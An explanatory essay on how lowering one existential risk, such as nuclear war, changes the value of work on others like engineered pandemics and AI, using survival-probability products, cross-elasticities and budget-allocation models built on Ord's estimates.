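# How reducing one existential risk changes the value of reducing the others

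## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are four of the main candidates. These risks all threaten the same future, so a change in one may alter the value of reducing the others. This effect is easy to miss when we estimate the risks, and compare work on them, one at a time.

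Suppose a foundation funds work on biosecurity and AI safety, and it learns that the risk from nuclear war has halved. Should it now value those two programmes more, less, or the same? It might value them more, because escaping an engineered pandemic is worth more when the world is less likely to destroy itself with nuclear weapons afterwards. It might value the biosecurity programme less if part of it consists of food stores and shelters that would also have helped the survivors of a nuclear war, since that part would now be less useful. And if the nuclear risk was tiny to begin with, halving it may change the value of both programmes too little to matter.

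The reason the estimate fell also matters. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord separates two kinds of good news about climate change. Emissions are lower than they would have been because people acted, and that lowered the risk itself. Estimates of climate sensitivity (the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) narrowed because scientists learned more, which means the risk had been lower all along. Both kinds of news initially count the same for the foundation, since it has to act on its best estimate either way. The difference matters when the cause of the fall has other effects. For example, a thaw between nuclear powers might also make a treaty on laboratory safety easier to get, while a better model of nuclear winter wouldn't.

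*Survival probability* is the chance of avoiding a given existential catastrophe, or all of them, over a stated period. *Background risk* is all existential risk other than the risk somebody is working on, so it differs between funders. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Ord about his book *The Precipice*, in which he estimates total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. If that is right, and the separate risks are independent, background risk is roughly 14 per cent for a funder of pandemic prevention. It is only roughly 7 per cent for a funder of AI safety, because AI makes up so much of the total.

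Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, rather than to the time when people die. For an asteroid, that would be the last day on which anyone could have launched a deflection mission. This affects which of two overlapping catastrophes comes first, since a slow one can become irreversible long before it kills anybody.

*Marginal value* is the expected good that one more unit of effort, such as another million dollars or another researcher, would do. Work on an enormous risk can have little marginal value if nobody knows how to reduce the risk or if thousands of people are already working on it.

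### Three effects in one formula

Three different things can happen to the marginal value of work on a risk, and it is easy to run them together. Returns within that field may diminish. A change in some other risk may alter what success in the field is worth. Or the change may alter how easy success is to achieve. A standard formula from the effective altruism movement keeps them apart:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

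The three factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky devised an informal version of the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project for choosing causes to fund. The numerical version comes from *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which models the value of an extra dollar of research when nobody can tell how hard the problem is. In the model, the dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by *k/z*, where *z* is everything spent so far and *k* is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner brings a benefit *B*, the dollar is worth *kB/z*. This is the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness, although Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the framework.

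The middle factor is an elasticity, meaning a ratio of two percentage changes. For a risk *r* and resources *x*, tractability is

$$T=-\frac{\Delta r/r}{\Delta x/x}$$

or, in words, the percentage of the risk that disappears for each one per cent more resources. Suppose the world spends a billion dollars a year on preventing engineered pandemics (an invented round sum), the risk is 1 in 30, and *T* is 0.1. Another 10 million dollars is one per cent more. It removes 0.1 per cent of the risk, which comes to a 1 in 30,000 chance of catastrophe.

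*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a version that is easier to picture. It estimates what fraction of the remaining problem would go away if direct effort doubled. When *T* is 0.1, that fraction is about 7 per cent. As a rough guide, 80,000 Hours suggests 10 to 100 per cent for problems where progress is easy and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow. Ten per cent corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.15, and 1 per cent to about 0.015.

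The three effects enter the calculation in different places. *Diminishing returns* involves a single risk, and means that each further unit of effort on it achieves less than the one before. It shows up first in the third factor. If the pandemic field spent two billion dollars a year, the same 10 million would add only half a per cent, and at the same tractability it would remove a 1 in 60,000 chance. Cotton-Barratt compares this to a gold rush in which the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground and the later ones need heavy machinery. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort solves about as much as the last.

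A change in another risk can affect either factor. If nuclear war becomes less likely, the first factor may rise: removing that 1 in 30,000 chance of a pandemic catastrophe may be worth more, because the future it protects is more likely to happen. (For independent risks, the overall probability of survival is the product of the separate survival probabilities.) If better relations between the nuclear powers also make laboratory inspections possible, the second factor rises, because the same 10 million dollars removes more of the pandemic risk. The changes in the two factors can have opposite signs and differ a good deal in size. Hardly anybody could measure a rise in tractability from 0.10 to 0.11, but it raises marginal value by a tenth.

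Unlike importance, though, tractability can vary only within limits. Cotton-Barratt finds that it depends on the logarithm of how much more work a problem might need, so for problems that are plausibly soluble it rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* allows a wider range, and considers it a very strong claim that one cause is a hundred times more tractable than another.

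The effects mix easily in practice. For example, Ord reports that the MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45 per cent of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, then withdrew from the field. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar for the remaining work would do about 1.8 times as much as before. But nuclear experts also had to leave for other careers, which probably makes that work less tractable. Meanwhile, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the nuclear risk, so each percentage point of progress would remove more risk. These effects all concern the value of nuclear work, and the formula has no term for what they imply about the value of biosecurity work. 80,000 Hours says that a problem's scale should ideally include the spillover benefits for other problems, but its method scores each problem on its own.

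### Complements and substitutes

In economists' terms, two risks are *complements* if lowering one raises the marginal value of work on the other. For example, suppose a traveller has to catch a train and then a ferry. If the train becomes more reliable, she gains more from improvements to the ferry's reliability, because she will more often be at the quay when it sails.

Two risks, or two defences, are *substitutes* if progress on one reduces the marginal value of work on the other. Someone who has left a spare key with a neighbour gains much less from hiding another under a flowerpot. Protection against catastrophe can work this way because a catastrophe causes extinction only if prevention fails to stop it, response fails to contain it, and resilience fails to keep some people alive. Each of these three barriers is a *defence layer*, and if one is very good, the next may add little protection.

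The *cross-elasticity* is the percentage change in the marginal value of work on one risk when another risk rises by one per cent. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. If the cross-elasticity of biosecurity work with respect to nuclear risk were −0.2, a 10 per cent fall in nuclear risk would make biosecurity work about 2 per cent more valuable. If it were zero, the foundation could ignore the change in nuclear risk when valuing biosecurity work.

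Whether two risks are complements or substitutes can change with the circumstances. They may be complements if any catastrophe would kill everyone, but substitutes if some people could survive the first one. The relationship can also change with a *risk factor*, something such as a war between great powers that raises existential risk mainly by making other catastrophes more likely or harder to survive.

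### How large the four risks might be

Worked examples need probabilities, and the best-known set covering all four risks is Ord's from 2020. Each figure is his own best guess for the next hundred years. In 2024 he said which way he thought the risks had moved since.

| Risk | Ord's 2020 estimate | As a percentage | Direction by 2024, in Ord's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% | Mixed |
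| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Down |

Ord usually rounds these numbers to the nearest factor of ten, and in 2024 he kept them because none had changed that much. He pointed out that emissions are no longer on the worst of the standard pathways, and that the likely range for climate sensitivity had narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. On nuclear risk, he cited the war in Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race.

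Ord's figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity mostly went on ignoring these risks, his total for the century would be about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6. The lower number is the right starting point for a funder adding a little to everyone else's work, since it already includes what the others will probably do. A government deciding whether to abandon a whole field would need a number closer to the higher one.

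More recent estimates for AI are often higher than Ord's, or cover a shorter period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. That is at least as high as Ord's figure for AI, which covers a century and includes existential catastrophes other than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has given a figure of 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He also said that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

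Forecasting projects are more systematic, but their estimates don't agree any more closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which both experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The question was about a death toll, so the answer is not a probability of extinction. In the institute's 2022 tournament, domain experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity this century, at 4 per cent against about 2 per cent. This reverses Ord's order, but for a much smaller catastrophe that most people would survive.

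Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the tournament's two groups had done about equally well overall. Their short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates. Individual answers also vary far more than the group figures suggest. In titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

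That spread helps explain why *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such forecasts as a basis for government decisions. Whether two risks are complements or substitutes can depend more on how they are connected than on how large they are, so the direction of an effect may be the same for a pessimist and an optimist. The size of the effect will differ, because halving a risk of 1 in 10 removes 100 times as much risk as halving one of 1 in 1,000. Ord's figures are therefore best treated as one set of inputs that a sceptic can swap for another.

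### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

A probability "over the next century" can also describe two different patterns of risk. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as some condition lasts. Nuclear arsenals are the usual example, because each year they exist brings another chance of war. If the risk were a steady 1 in 1,000 per century, it would add up to about 1 per cent over ten centuries and about 63 per cent over a thousand centuries. Ord uses the same arithmetic to show that natural risks must be small. Humanity has lasted some 2,000 centuries, and at a risk of 1 per cent per century, its chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion.

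A *transition risk* is a risk that humanity faces once, while going through a change. Ord treats AI this way. He estimates a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity then doesn't survive the transition in control of its future, for a total risk of 10 per cent. Postponing the transition doesn't reduce the 20 per cent unless somebody uses the extra time to prepare. Each year of delay also exposes humanity to another year of every state risk.

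Some risks are hard to classify. Engineered pandemics look like a state risk as long as many people have the means to make a dangerous pathogen, but a single breakthrough in biotechnology could also bring a short period of unusual danger. AI might be a state risk too, if each new generation of systems needs its own safety work.

The distinction matters for the foundation with the nuclear news because "halved" doesn't specify how long the reduction lasts. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, a treaty that halves it for ten years and then lapses removes only 5 per cent of the century's total, compared with half for a treaty that holds for the whole hundred years.

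## Independent risks are complements, usually weak ones

The simplest answer to the foundation's question assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that whether one catastrophe would happen has no bearing on whether another would. It also assumes that everything is lost if any one catastrophe happens, and that surviving is worth the same whichever risk people averted. Under these assumptions, a fall in nuclear risk makes the biosecurity and AI safety programmes more valuable. But with the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), halving nuclear risk adds only about 0.05 per cent to their value.

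The premise that any one catastrophe loses everything sets existential risks apart from ordinary ones. Someone who owns two houses still cares about a flood in one after a fire has destroyed the other. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that once one existential catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which of the others happen too. They therefore call the incentives multiplicative, in contrast with the additive incentives of most decisions. The premise that survival has a fixed value is also common. The reference entry *Total existential risk* compares risks by their share of the total, which makes sense only if they differ in probability but hardly in severity.

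### The survival product

Let $r_i$ be the chance that catastrophe *i* would happen during the period if no other catastrophe came first. Humanity survives that risk with probability $1-r_i$. Because the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product

$$S=(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n)$$

and if the future is worth *V*, its expected value is *VS*. Now suppose that somebody cuts risk *i* by a small amount *d*. Only one term of the product changes, from $1-r_i$ to $1-r_i+d$, so the expected value rises by

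$$V\,d\prod_{j\neq i}(1-r_j)$$

which is *Vd* times the chance of surviving everything else. The risk $r_i$ itself has dropped out. Taking one percentage point off a risk is worth the same whether it falls from 50 per cent to 49 or from 2 per cent to 1. But every other risk is still there, and lowering any of them makes its term larger. So under the three premises all existential risks are complements of one another.

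Ord puts the existential risk over the coming century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. In 3,000 possible versions of that century, AI would destroy the future in 300 and a pandemic would in 100. Since the risks are independent, these groups overlap in 10 cases. A programme that ended pandemic risk would therefore save only 90 centuries, because AI would destroy the future anyway in the other 10. If somebody had already eliminated the risk from AI, the same programme would save all 100, which is 11 per cent more.

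### How large the effect is

The cross-elasticity follows in one step. The marginal value of work on risk *i* contains $r_j$ only in the factor $1-r_j$. If $r_j$ rises by one per cent of itself, that factor shrinks by $r_j/(1-r_j)$ per cent, and so does the value of the work:

$$E_{ij}=-\frac{r_j}{1-r_j}$$

The fraction is the odds of catastrophe *j*, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It is always positive, so the cross-elasticity is always negative. It also doesn't depend on $r_i$, so news about AI changes the value of biosecurity and nuclear work by the same percentage. News about a large risk changes the value of work on a small one a good deal, but news about a small risk hardly changes the value of work on a large one.

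Unlike most elasticities, this one is exact even for large changes, because the value of work on risk *i* falls linearly as $r_j$ rises. The table uses Ord's estimates, followed by two much more pessimistic figures for AI.

| The other risk | Its probability | Cross-elasticity | Gain if it halves | Gain if it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (or climate change) | 0.1% | −0.001 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
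| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | −0.034 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| AI | 10% | −0.11 | 5.6% | 11% |
| AI, at even odds | 50% | −1 | 50% | 100% |
| AI, on a very pessimistic view | 90% | −9 | 450% | 900% |

The first row describes the foundation's situation. Even eliminating nuclear risk entirely would raise the value of AI safety work by only 0.1 per cent, too little for any evaluation of a research programme to detect. The cross-elasticity would reach −0.2 only if the probability of nuclear war were 1 in 6, which is Ord's estimate for all existential risks combined.

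The effect is large in the bottom row. If AI risk were 90 per cent, cutting it to 80 would double humanity's chance of surviving AI, from 10 per cent to 20, and so double the value of all work on nuclear war. The same cut of ten percentage points from Ord's estimate of 10 per cent would raise the value of nuclear work by 11 per cent. A given reduction in one risk adds more to the value of work on the others when the chance of surviving that risk was low to begin with. Even after the doubling, cutting nuclear risk by a percentage point would be worth only about a fifth as much as cutting AI risk by another point.

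Since Ord usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, an AI risk of 3 per cent and one of 30 per cent are both roughly compatible with his estimate of 1 in 10. Ending AI risk would make biosecurity 3 per cent more valuable in the first case and 43 per cent more valuable in the second.

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers civilisations that face *N* independent threats and starts from complete ignorance about how large the risks are. Before adjusting for other evidence, it treats every survival rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely for each threat. The average chance of surviving each threat is then a half, and the chance of surviving them all is $2^{-N}$, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten threats. Under that assumption, removing any one threat would double the value of work on all the rest. Few people who estimate existential risks are anywhere near this ignorant about asteroids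 or volcanoes, but published estimates of the risk from AI range roughly from almost zero to almost certain. Much of the case for a strong effect therefore depends on how seriously one takes the high estimates for AI.

### When one risk is much larger than another

Because the chances of surviving independent risks multiply, removing the larger of two risks does more good than its size alone would suggest. In Appendix D of the book, Ord considers a world with a risk of 10 per cent and another of 90 per cent, which together make a total risk of 91 per cent. Removing the 10 per cent risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, to 90 per cent, while removing the 90 per cent risk lowers it by 81 points, to 10 per cent. Removing the larger risk therefore does 81 times as much good, although that risk is only nine times as probable.

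The factor of 81 is the ratio of the odds, which are 9 to 1 for a risk of 90 per cent and 1 to 9 for a risk of 10 per cent. For any two independent risks, the values of eliminating them are in the same ratio as their odds. When the risks are small, their odds nearly equal their probabilities, so comparing the probabilities gives nearly the same ratio. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a review of Ord's chapter on comparing the risks, uses this approximation. It compares an AI risk of 1 in 6 with an asteroid risk of 1 in 100,000, and concludes that eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. The exact ratio is about 20,000, but the difference hardly matters given how uncertain the 1 in 6 is.

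Ord's example, with one risk of 10 per cent and another of 90 per cent, shows this complementarity. Removing only the smaller risk raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, and removing only the larger raises it by 81. Removing both raises it from 9 per cent to 100, a gain of 91 points, which is nine more than the two separate gains combined. The difference arises because removing the smaller risk adds ten points instead of one if the larger is already gone. A funder of work on the smaller risk in such a world should therefore care a great deal about whether anyone will solve the larger one.

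Elga and colleagues give an example in which the larger of two improvements adds less to overall survival. Humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, independent one, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 per cent. One project would raise the 4 to 9, and another would raise the 40 to 80, an improvement eight times as large in percentage points. But the first project raises overall survival to 3.6 per cent and the second only to 3.2. Each point gained against one catastrophe is multiplied by the chance of surviving the other, so a point from the first project adds 0.4 points to overall survival, while a point from the second adds 0.04.

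### A third risk drops out of the comparison

The foundation has to choose between AI safety and biosecurity, and nuclear war is a third risk. Let $d_{AI}$ and $d_{bio}$ be the amounts of risk that an extra dollar removes in each programme. The ratio of their marginal values is

$$\frac{M_{AI}}{M_{bio}}=\frac{d_{AI}}{d_{bio}}\times\frac{1-r_{bio}}{1-r_{AI}}$$

The chance of surviving a nuclear war appears in both marginal values, so it cancels, as do climate change and every other risk outside the comparison. With Ord's figures the last fraction is 1.07, so reducing AI risk by one percentage point is worth 7 per cent more than reducing pandemic risk by one point, whatever the level of nuclear risk. Even if nuclear risk fell from 90 per cent to 10, both programmes would become nine times as valuable, and the foundation would have no reason to move money between them.

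News about AI affects this foundation's choice differently, because AI is one of the two risks it is comparing. If AI risk falls, reducing pandemic risk by one percentage point becomes more valuable, but reducing AI risk by the same amount does not. Less AI risk also remains, so removing one per cent of it does less good. Both changes favour biosecurity, though how much money should move also depends on how quickly returns diminish in each field.

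News that nuclear risk has halved can still affect how much the foundation spends on existential risk in total. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) compares biosecurity with health charities that can save a year of life for about $100. Most of the benefit of giving a child a bed net this year comes within a few decades, so it depends much less than biosecurity's on whether humanity survives the century. If a biosecurity programme also cost $100 per life-year, halving nuclear risk would lower that to $99.95, which wouldn't persuade a donor to switch from the charity, but eliminating AI risk would lower it to $90, which might.

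Other long-term projects share this gain. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk and impatience, models a planner who cares about future generations as much as the present one. If the population is constant and there is no other source of impatience, the planner discounts the future only for the risk of extinction. A fall in nuclear risk would make that planner value every long-term project more, including basic science or a better constitution. It would therefore strengthen the case for choosing existential risk work over projects whose benefits come soon, but do much less to strengthen the case for choosing it over other long-term ones.

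### The exchange between Grilo and Elga

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, posted a summary of his paper with Zhu and Griffiths on the EA Forum, where a commenter, Vasco Grilo, challenged the paper's relevance at realistic levels of risk. One of its examples has three disasters with probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent, which leaves humanity a 0.08 per cent chance of survival. Grilo thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100 per cent. In that case, he argued, one can add up the reductions in the separate risks and, leaving diminishing returns aside, spend everything on whichever risk falls most per dollar.

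Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero, and noted that Ord says so too. Grilo replied that they needn't be that close, and that 10 per cent is low enough. If two projects cut two risks by $d_1$ and $d_2$, overall survival rises by

$$(1-r_2)\,d_1+(1-r_1)\,d_2+d_1d_2$$

When neither risk exceeds 10 per cent, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1. For small projects the last term is negligible, so the total gain is close to $d_1+d_2$.

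This is the usual shortcut of adding small probabilities. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* shows why it works and where it fails. The chance that something with probability *p* happens at least once in two independent tries is $2p-p^2$, and for small *p* the square hardly matters. For a coin, the shortcut would wrongly make a tail in two tosses certain. Ord's figures for the four risks are small enough for the shortcut to work. They add up to 13.5 per cent, and the exact total is 13.2.

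In reply, Elga compared two projects, each of which raises the chance of surviving a different risk by the same small amount. Their benefits differ only because each project's benefit depends on the chance of surviving the other risk. If the survival probabilities are 90 and 99 per cent, the project aimed at the more dangerous risk does 10 per cent more good. If they are 80 and 99 per cent, it does about 24 per cent more. Elga concluded that the starting level of risk makes some difference, but only a modest one when survival probabilities are above 90 per cent.

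They agreed about the mathematics from the start, and about most of the practical implications by the end. Grilo seems right that somebody who accepts his estimates can ignore the effect when ranking causes, because an error of 10 per cent is trivial when the tractability of two problems may differ by a factor of ten. But his estimates may be wrong, and they cover only near-term extinction. Ord's broader, century-long estimate of 10 per cent for AI is exactly at Grilo's boundary, and Hinton's range of 10 to 20 per cent runs from there to the figure in Elga's second example.

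Grilo's threshold is also more useful for ranking risks than for judging how much reducing any of them is worth. Ten independent risks of 10 per cent each would all satisfy it. But the chance of surviving any nine of them would be only 39 per cent, so success against the tenth would be worth 39 per cent of what it would be worth in an otherwise safe world. Comparing any two of the ten would still be easy, because the other eight reduce the value of working on each by the same factor.

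### Where the premises may fail

Independence fails if the risks share causes or defences. In an example from the reference entry *Compound existential risk*, climate change raises international tensions, which set off an AI race. Cutting emissions would then also lower AI risk, and this effect could easily matter more than the 0.1 per cent in the table.

The premise that any one catastrophe loses everything fails if some people survive the first and can recover, because whether they face a second then matters very much.

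There are two reasons to doubt that the value of survival is fixed. Thorstad objects that existential risk recurs, so humanity also has to survive the risks of the next century and the one after that. If those risks stay high, the future that a biosecurity programme saves is probably short. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that pessimism about risk greatly reduces the value of mitigating it, by far more than the single product above implies. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that futures aren't all or nothing, because the values and institutions locked in this century could have lasting effects even without an existential catastrophe.

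The order of the risks does not change the product of the survival probabilities. Order would matter if a safe transition to advanced AI reduced the later risks, but then the risks would not be independent. It would also matter if the years before a catastrophe had substantial value of their own, but then the value of survival would not be fixed.

The step from risks to dollars also relies on the unstated assumption that a dollar removes the same amount of risk however much others have already spent and whatever happens to the other risks. With diminishing returns, a dollar removes less risk as others spend more. The amount also changes when governments and donors respond to a safer world by moving their money.

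## Diminishing returns and the division of a fixed budget

How a funder should divide a fixed budget among risks depends mainly on how fast returns diminish within each field, and much less on how far progress in one field raises the value of work in the others. If nuclear risk falls for some outside reason, a large share of the nuclear budget may be better spent elsewhere, even though work on the other risks has become only slightly more valuable.

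### When every dollar removes the same amount of risk

Elga and colleagues solve the simplest version of the problem. A budget *B* has to cover several independent risks, and money reduces each of them in a straight line. Humanity's chance of surviving risk *i* is $s_i$ before any spending, and spending $v_i$ on it raises that chance to $s_i+a_iv_i$. The constant $a_i$, which they call addressability, is the gain in survival probability per unit of money. The funder wants to maximise the chance of surviving everything,

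$$\prod_i\,(s_i+a_iv_i)$$

and the budget is too small to eliminate any risk completely.

Spending one more unit on risk *i* raises this product by the proportion

$$\frac{a_i}{s_i+a_iv_i}=\frac{1}{s_i/a_i+v_i}$$

so the ratio $c_i=s_i/a_i$ determines priority. Elga and colleagues call it *complacency*. A funder can afford to be complacent about a risk if humanity will probably survive it anyway, or if money would do little about it. The ratio is an amount of money, namely what the existing chance of survival would have cost at today's price. The next dollar should go to whichever risk has the lowest total of complacency and money already received.

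This is like pouring water into a trough with an uneven floor. Complacency is the height of the floor, the money fills the lowest part first, and all the risks that get any money end up at the same level. With the risks numbered from the least complacency upwards, the best allocation is

$$v_i=\frac{B}{k}+(\bar c_k-c_i)\quad\text{for the first }k\text{ risks, and }0\text{ for the rest}$$

where $\bar c_k$ is the average complacency of the first *k* risks, and *k* is the largest number for which every one of them gets something. In words, share the budget equally among the risks worth funding, then give each one extra money if its complacency is below their average and less if it is above. The adjustment is exactly the difference from the average.

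Here is an example with a budget of 1.

| Risk | Survival before | Addressability | Complacency | Best allocation | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first two risks have an average complacency of 0.6. Each starts with half the budget, and 0.2 of the budget then moves from the second to the first. Both end at a level of 1.1, far below the third risk's 18, so the third gets nothing. This division raises the chance of surviving all three from about 7 per cent to 27. Spending everything on the first risk would raise it to 25 per cent, but an even three-way split would raise it only to 19, so in this case spreading the money too thinly is a much worse mistake than concentrating it too much.

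### Low risks and straight-line returns

The rule gives a different result when the risks are closer to most real estimates. If the whole budget could cut AI risk by one percentage point from Ord's 10 per cent, complacency about AI would be 0.9/0.01, or 90 budgets. If money worked equally well against engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 3.3 per cent, complacency about them would be about 97 budgets. The funder's one budget is too small to close a gap of seven, so all of it goes to AI.

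The funder should split the budget only if money is between 6 and 9 per cent more effective against pandemics than against AI. The whole budget would go to AI at 6 per cent and to pandemics at 9 per cent. Nobody can estimate effectiveness that precisely, so in practice the funder would put everything on one risk, as Vasco Grilo advised in his exchange with Elga.

When risks are low, the product of survival probabilities gives a funder hardly any reason to spread money across them. In this model, the reason has to come from diminishing returns to spending on each risk. If returns are constant and a funder can't tell which of two fields is better, it may as well pick one at random. If returns diminish and the two fields look the same to the funder, an even split is best, because the first dollars spent in a field reduce risk more than later ones.

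### Tractability times odds

A convenient way to model diminishing returns is to assume that the tractability of risk *i*, written $e_i$, is the same at every level of spending. Each doubling of spending then removes the same fraction of the remaining risk.

If spending on the risk is $x_i$, one per cent more costs $x_i/100$ and lowers the risk by $e_ir_i/100$. Humanity's chance of surviving that risk is $1-r_i$, so overall survival rises by the proportion $e_ir_i/(1-r_i)$ divided by 100. Dividing by the cost gives the proportional gain per dollar:

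$$\frac{e_i}{x_i}\times\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$$

At the best division, this must be the same for every risk, since otherwise the funder could do better by moving a dollar. Therefore

$$x_i\;\propto\;e_i\times\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}$$

Spending on each risk should be proportional to its tractability multiplied by its odds. If two risks are equally tractable but one has twice the odds, it should get twice the money.

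In this rule, $r_i$ is the risk that remains after the budget has been divided in the best way. A funder therefore has to guess an allocation, work out the remaining risks, use the rule to get a new allocation, and repeat. When tractability is low, a few rounds are enough because spending barely changes the risks.

The odds come in just as they did in Ord's example with risks of 10 and 90 per cent, although here the funder removes only part of each risk. Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, asks whether halving an extinction risk is equally valuable at every level. In a world that faces a 50 per cent risk and a 1 per cent risk once each, halving the larger is worth 99 times as much as halving the smaller. (Howes notes that the comparison changes if the risk recurs every year.)

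Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar formula for a single risk. He asks how much of its income a society should spend to make AI safer, even if it cares only about people alive today. In his model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of tractability, the risk, and the value of people's remaining lives in years of consumption. His starting values are a tractability of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a value of 180 years. Their product is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend nearly 2 per cent of its income on AI safety.

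If there are several independent risks, the same formula applies to each, except that the value of remaining life is multiplied by the chance of surviving the others. Any two risks can then be compared, as before, by multiplying each one's tractability by its odds. Jones says that other existential risks could enter his model through the discount factor, which is the weight the model gives to the future, and that they would hardly affect his results if they are small. This small effect is another instance of the weak complementarity between independent risks.

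Tractability can't stay constant all the way down to zero spending, because the formula would then make catastrophe certain. But with a tractability of 0.1, spending has to fall a thousandfold before the risk doubles, so this flaw matters little for a field that already has funding.

### When nuclear risk falls

In an invented example, one funder divides 100 million dollars among nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. With the best division, the remaining risks are 5, 5 and 10 per cent, and each has a tractability of 0.1. Relations between the nuclear powers then improve, which halves the nuclear risk at every level of spending. Recalculating the best division gives the following results.

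| | Risk before | Spending before (millions) | Risk after | Spending after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 24.3 | 2.6% | 14.4 |
| Engineered pandemics | 5% | 24.3 | 4.9% | 27.5 |
| AI | 10% | 51.4 | 9.9% | 58.1 |

Nuclear work loses about 40 per cent of its money, and the other two fields each gain 13 per cent. Complementarity accounts for very little of this shift. The fall in nuclear risk makes a given reduction in pandemic or AI risk 2.6 per cent more valuable, but it halves the value of cutting nuclear risk by one per cent, because half as much risk is left to remove.

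We can separate the two effects by imagining a funder that ignores complementarity and minimises the sum of the three risks. Before the thaw, this funder also spends equally on nuclear war and pandemics. Afterwards, it spends 53 per cent as much on nuclear war as on pandemics, compared with 52 per cent for the funder that accounts for complementarity.

Moving the money also changes the value of the next dollar. After the thaw but before any money moves, an extra dollar for pandemic prevention does 2.6 per cent more good than before. Once the extra 3 million has arrived, the next dollar does about 10 per cent less good than before the thaw, because the field has already used its better opportunities. Whether the thaw has made another dollar for pandemic prevention more valuable therefore depends on whether the money from nuclear work has already arrived.

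A foundation that funds only biosecurity and AI safety has no nuclear funding to reallocate, and it still has no reason to change the split between its two fields. The thaw would affect it mainly through how nuclear funders responded.

The reasoning so far assumes that when a risk falls, each dollar spent on it removes proportionally less, which may be wrong. Suppose the thaw makes deliberate attack less likely, but the funder pays for safeguards against accidental launch, which is as likely as before. Each dollar still removes the same number of percentage points of risk. Because total nuclear risk has halved, that is twice the share of it, so tractability has doubled. The halved odds and doubled tractability cancel in the rule, so nearly all the nuclear money should stay where it is. A funder should find out which part of the risk has fallen before cutting the programme.

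### Other return curves

The faster the value of the next dollar declines as spending grows, the less money should shift in response to news. Many models use isoelastic curves, on which the next dollar's value is proportional to $x^{-\eta}$, where *x* is spending so far and $\eta$ (eta) sets the speed of the decline. Two fields might have the same $\eta$, but with a dollar doing twice as much good in one as in the other at any given level of spending. The better field should then get $2^{1/\eta}$ times as much money, if the risks are low enough to ignore complementarity.

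| Return curve | η | Fall in the next dollar's value when spending doubles | Money for the better field, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | none | all of it |
| Open Philanthropy's model of GiveWell | 0.375 | 23% | 6.3 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 29% | 4 times |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| Constant tractability of 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% | 1.9 times |

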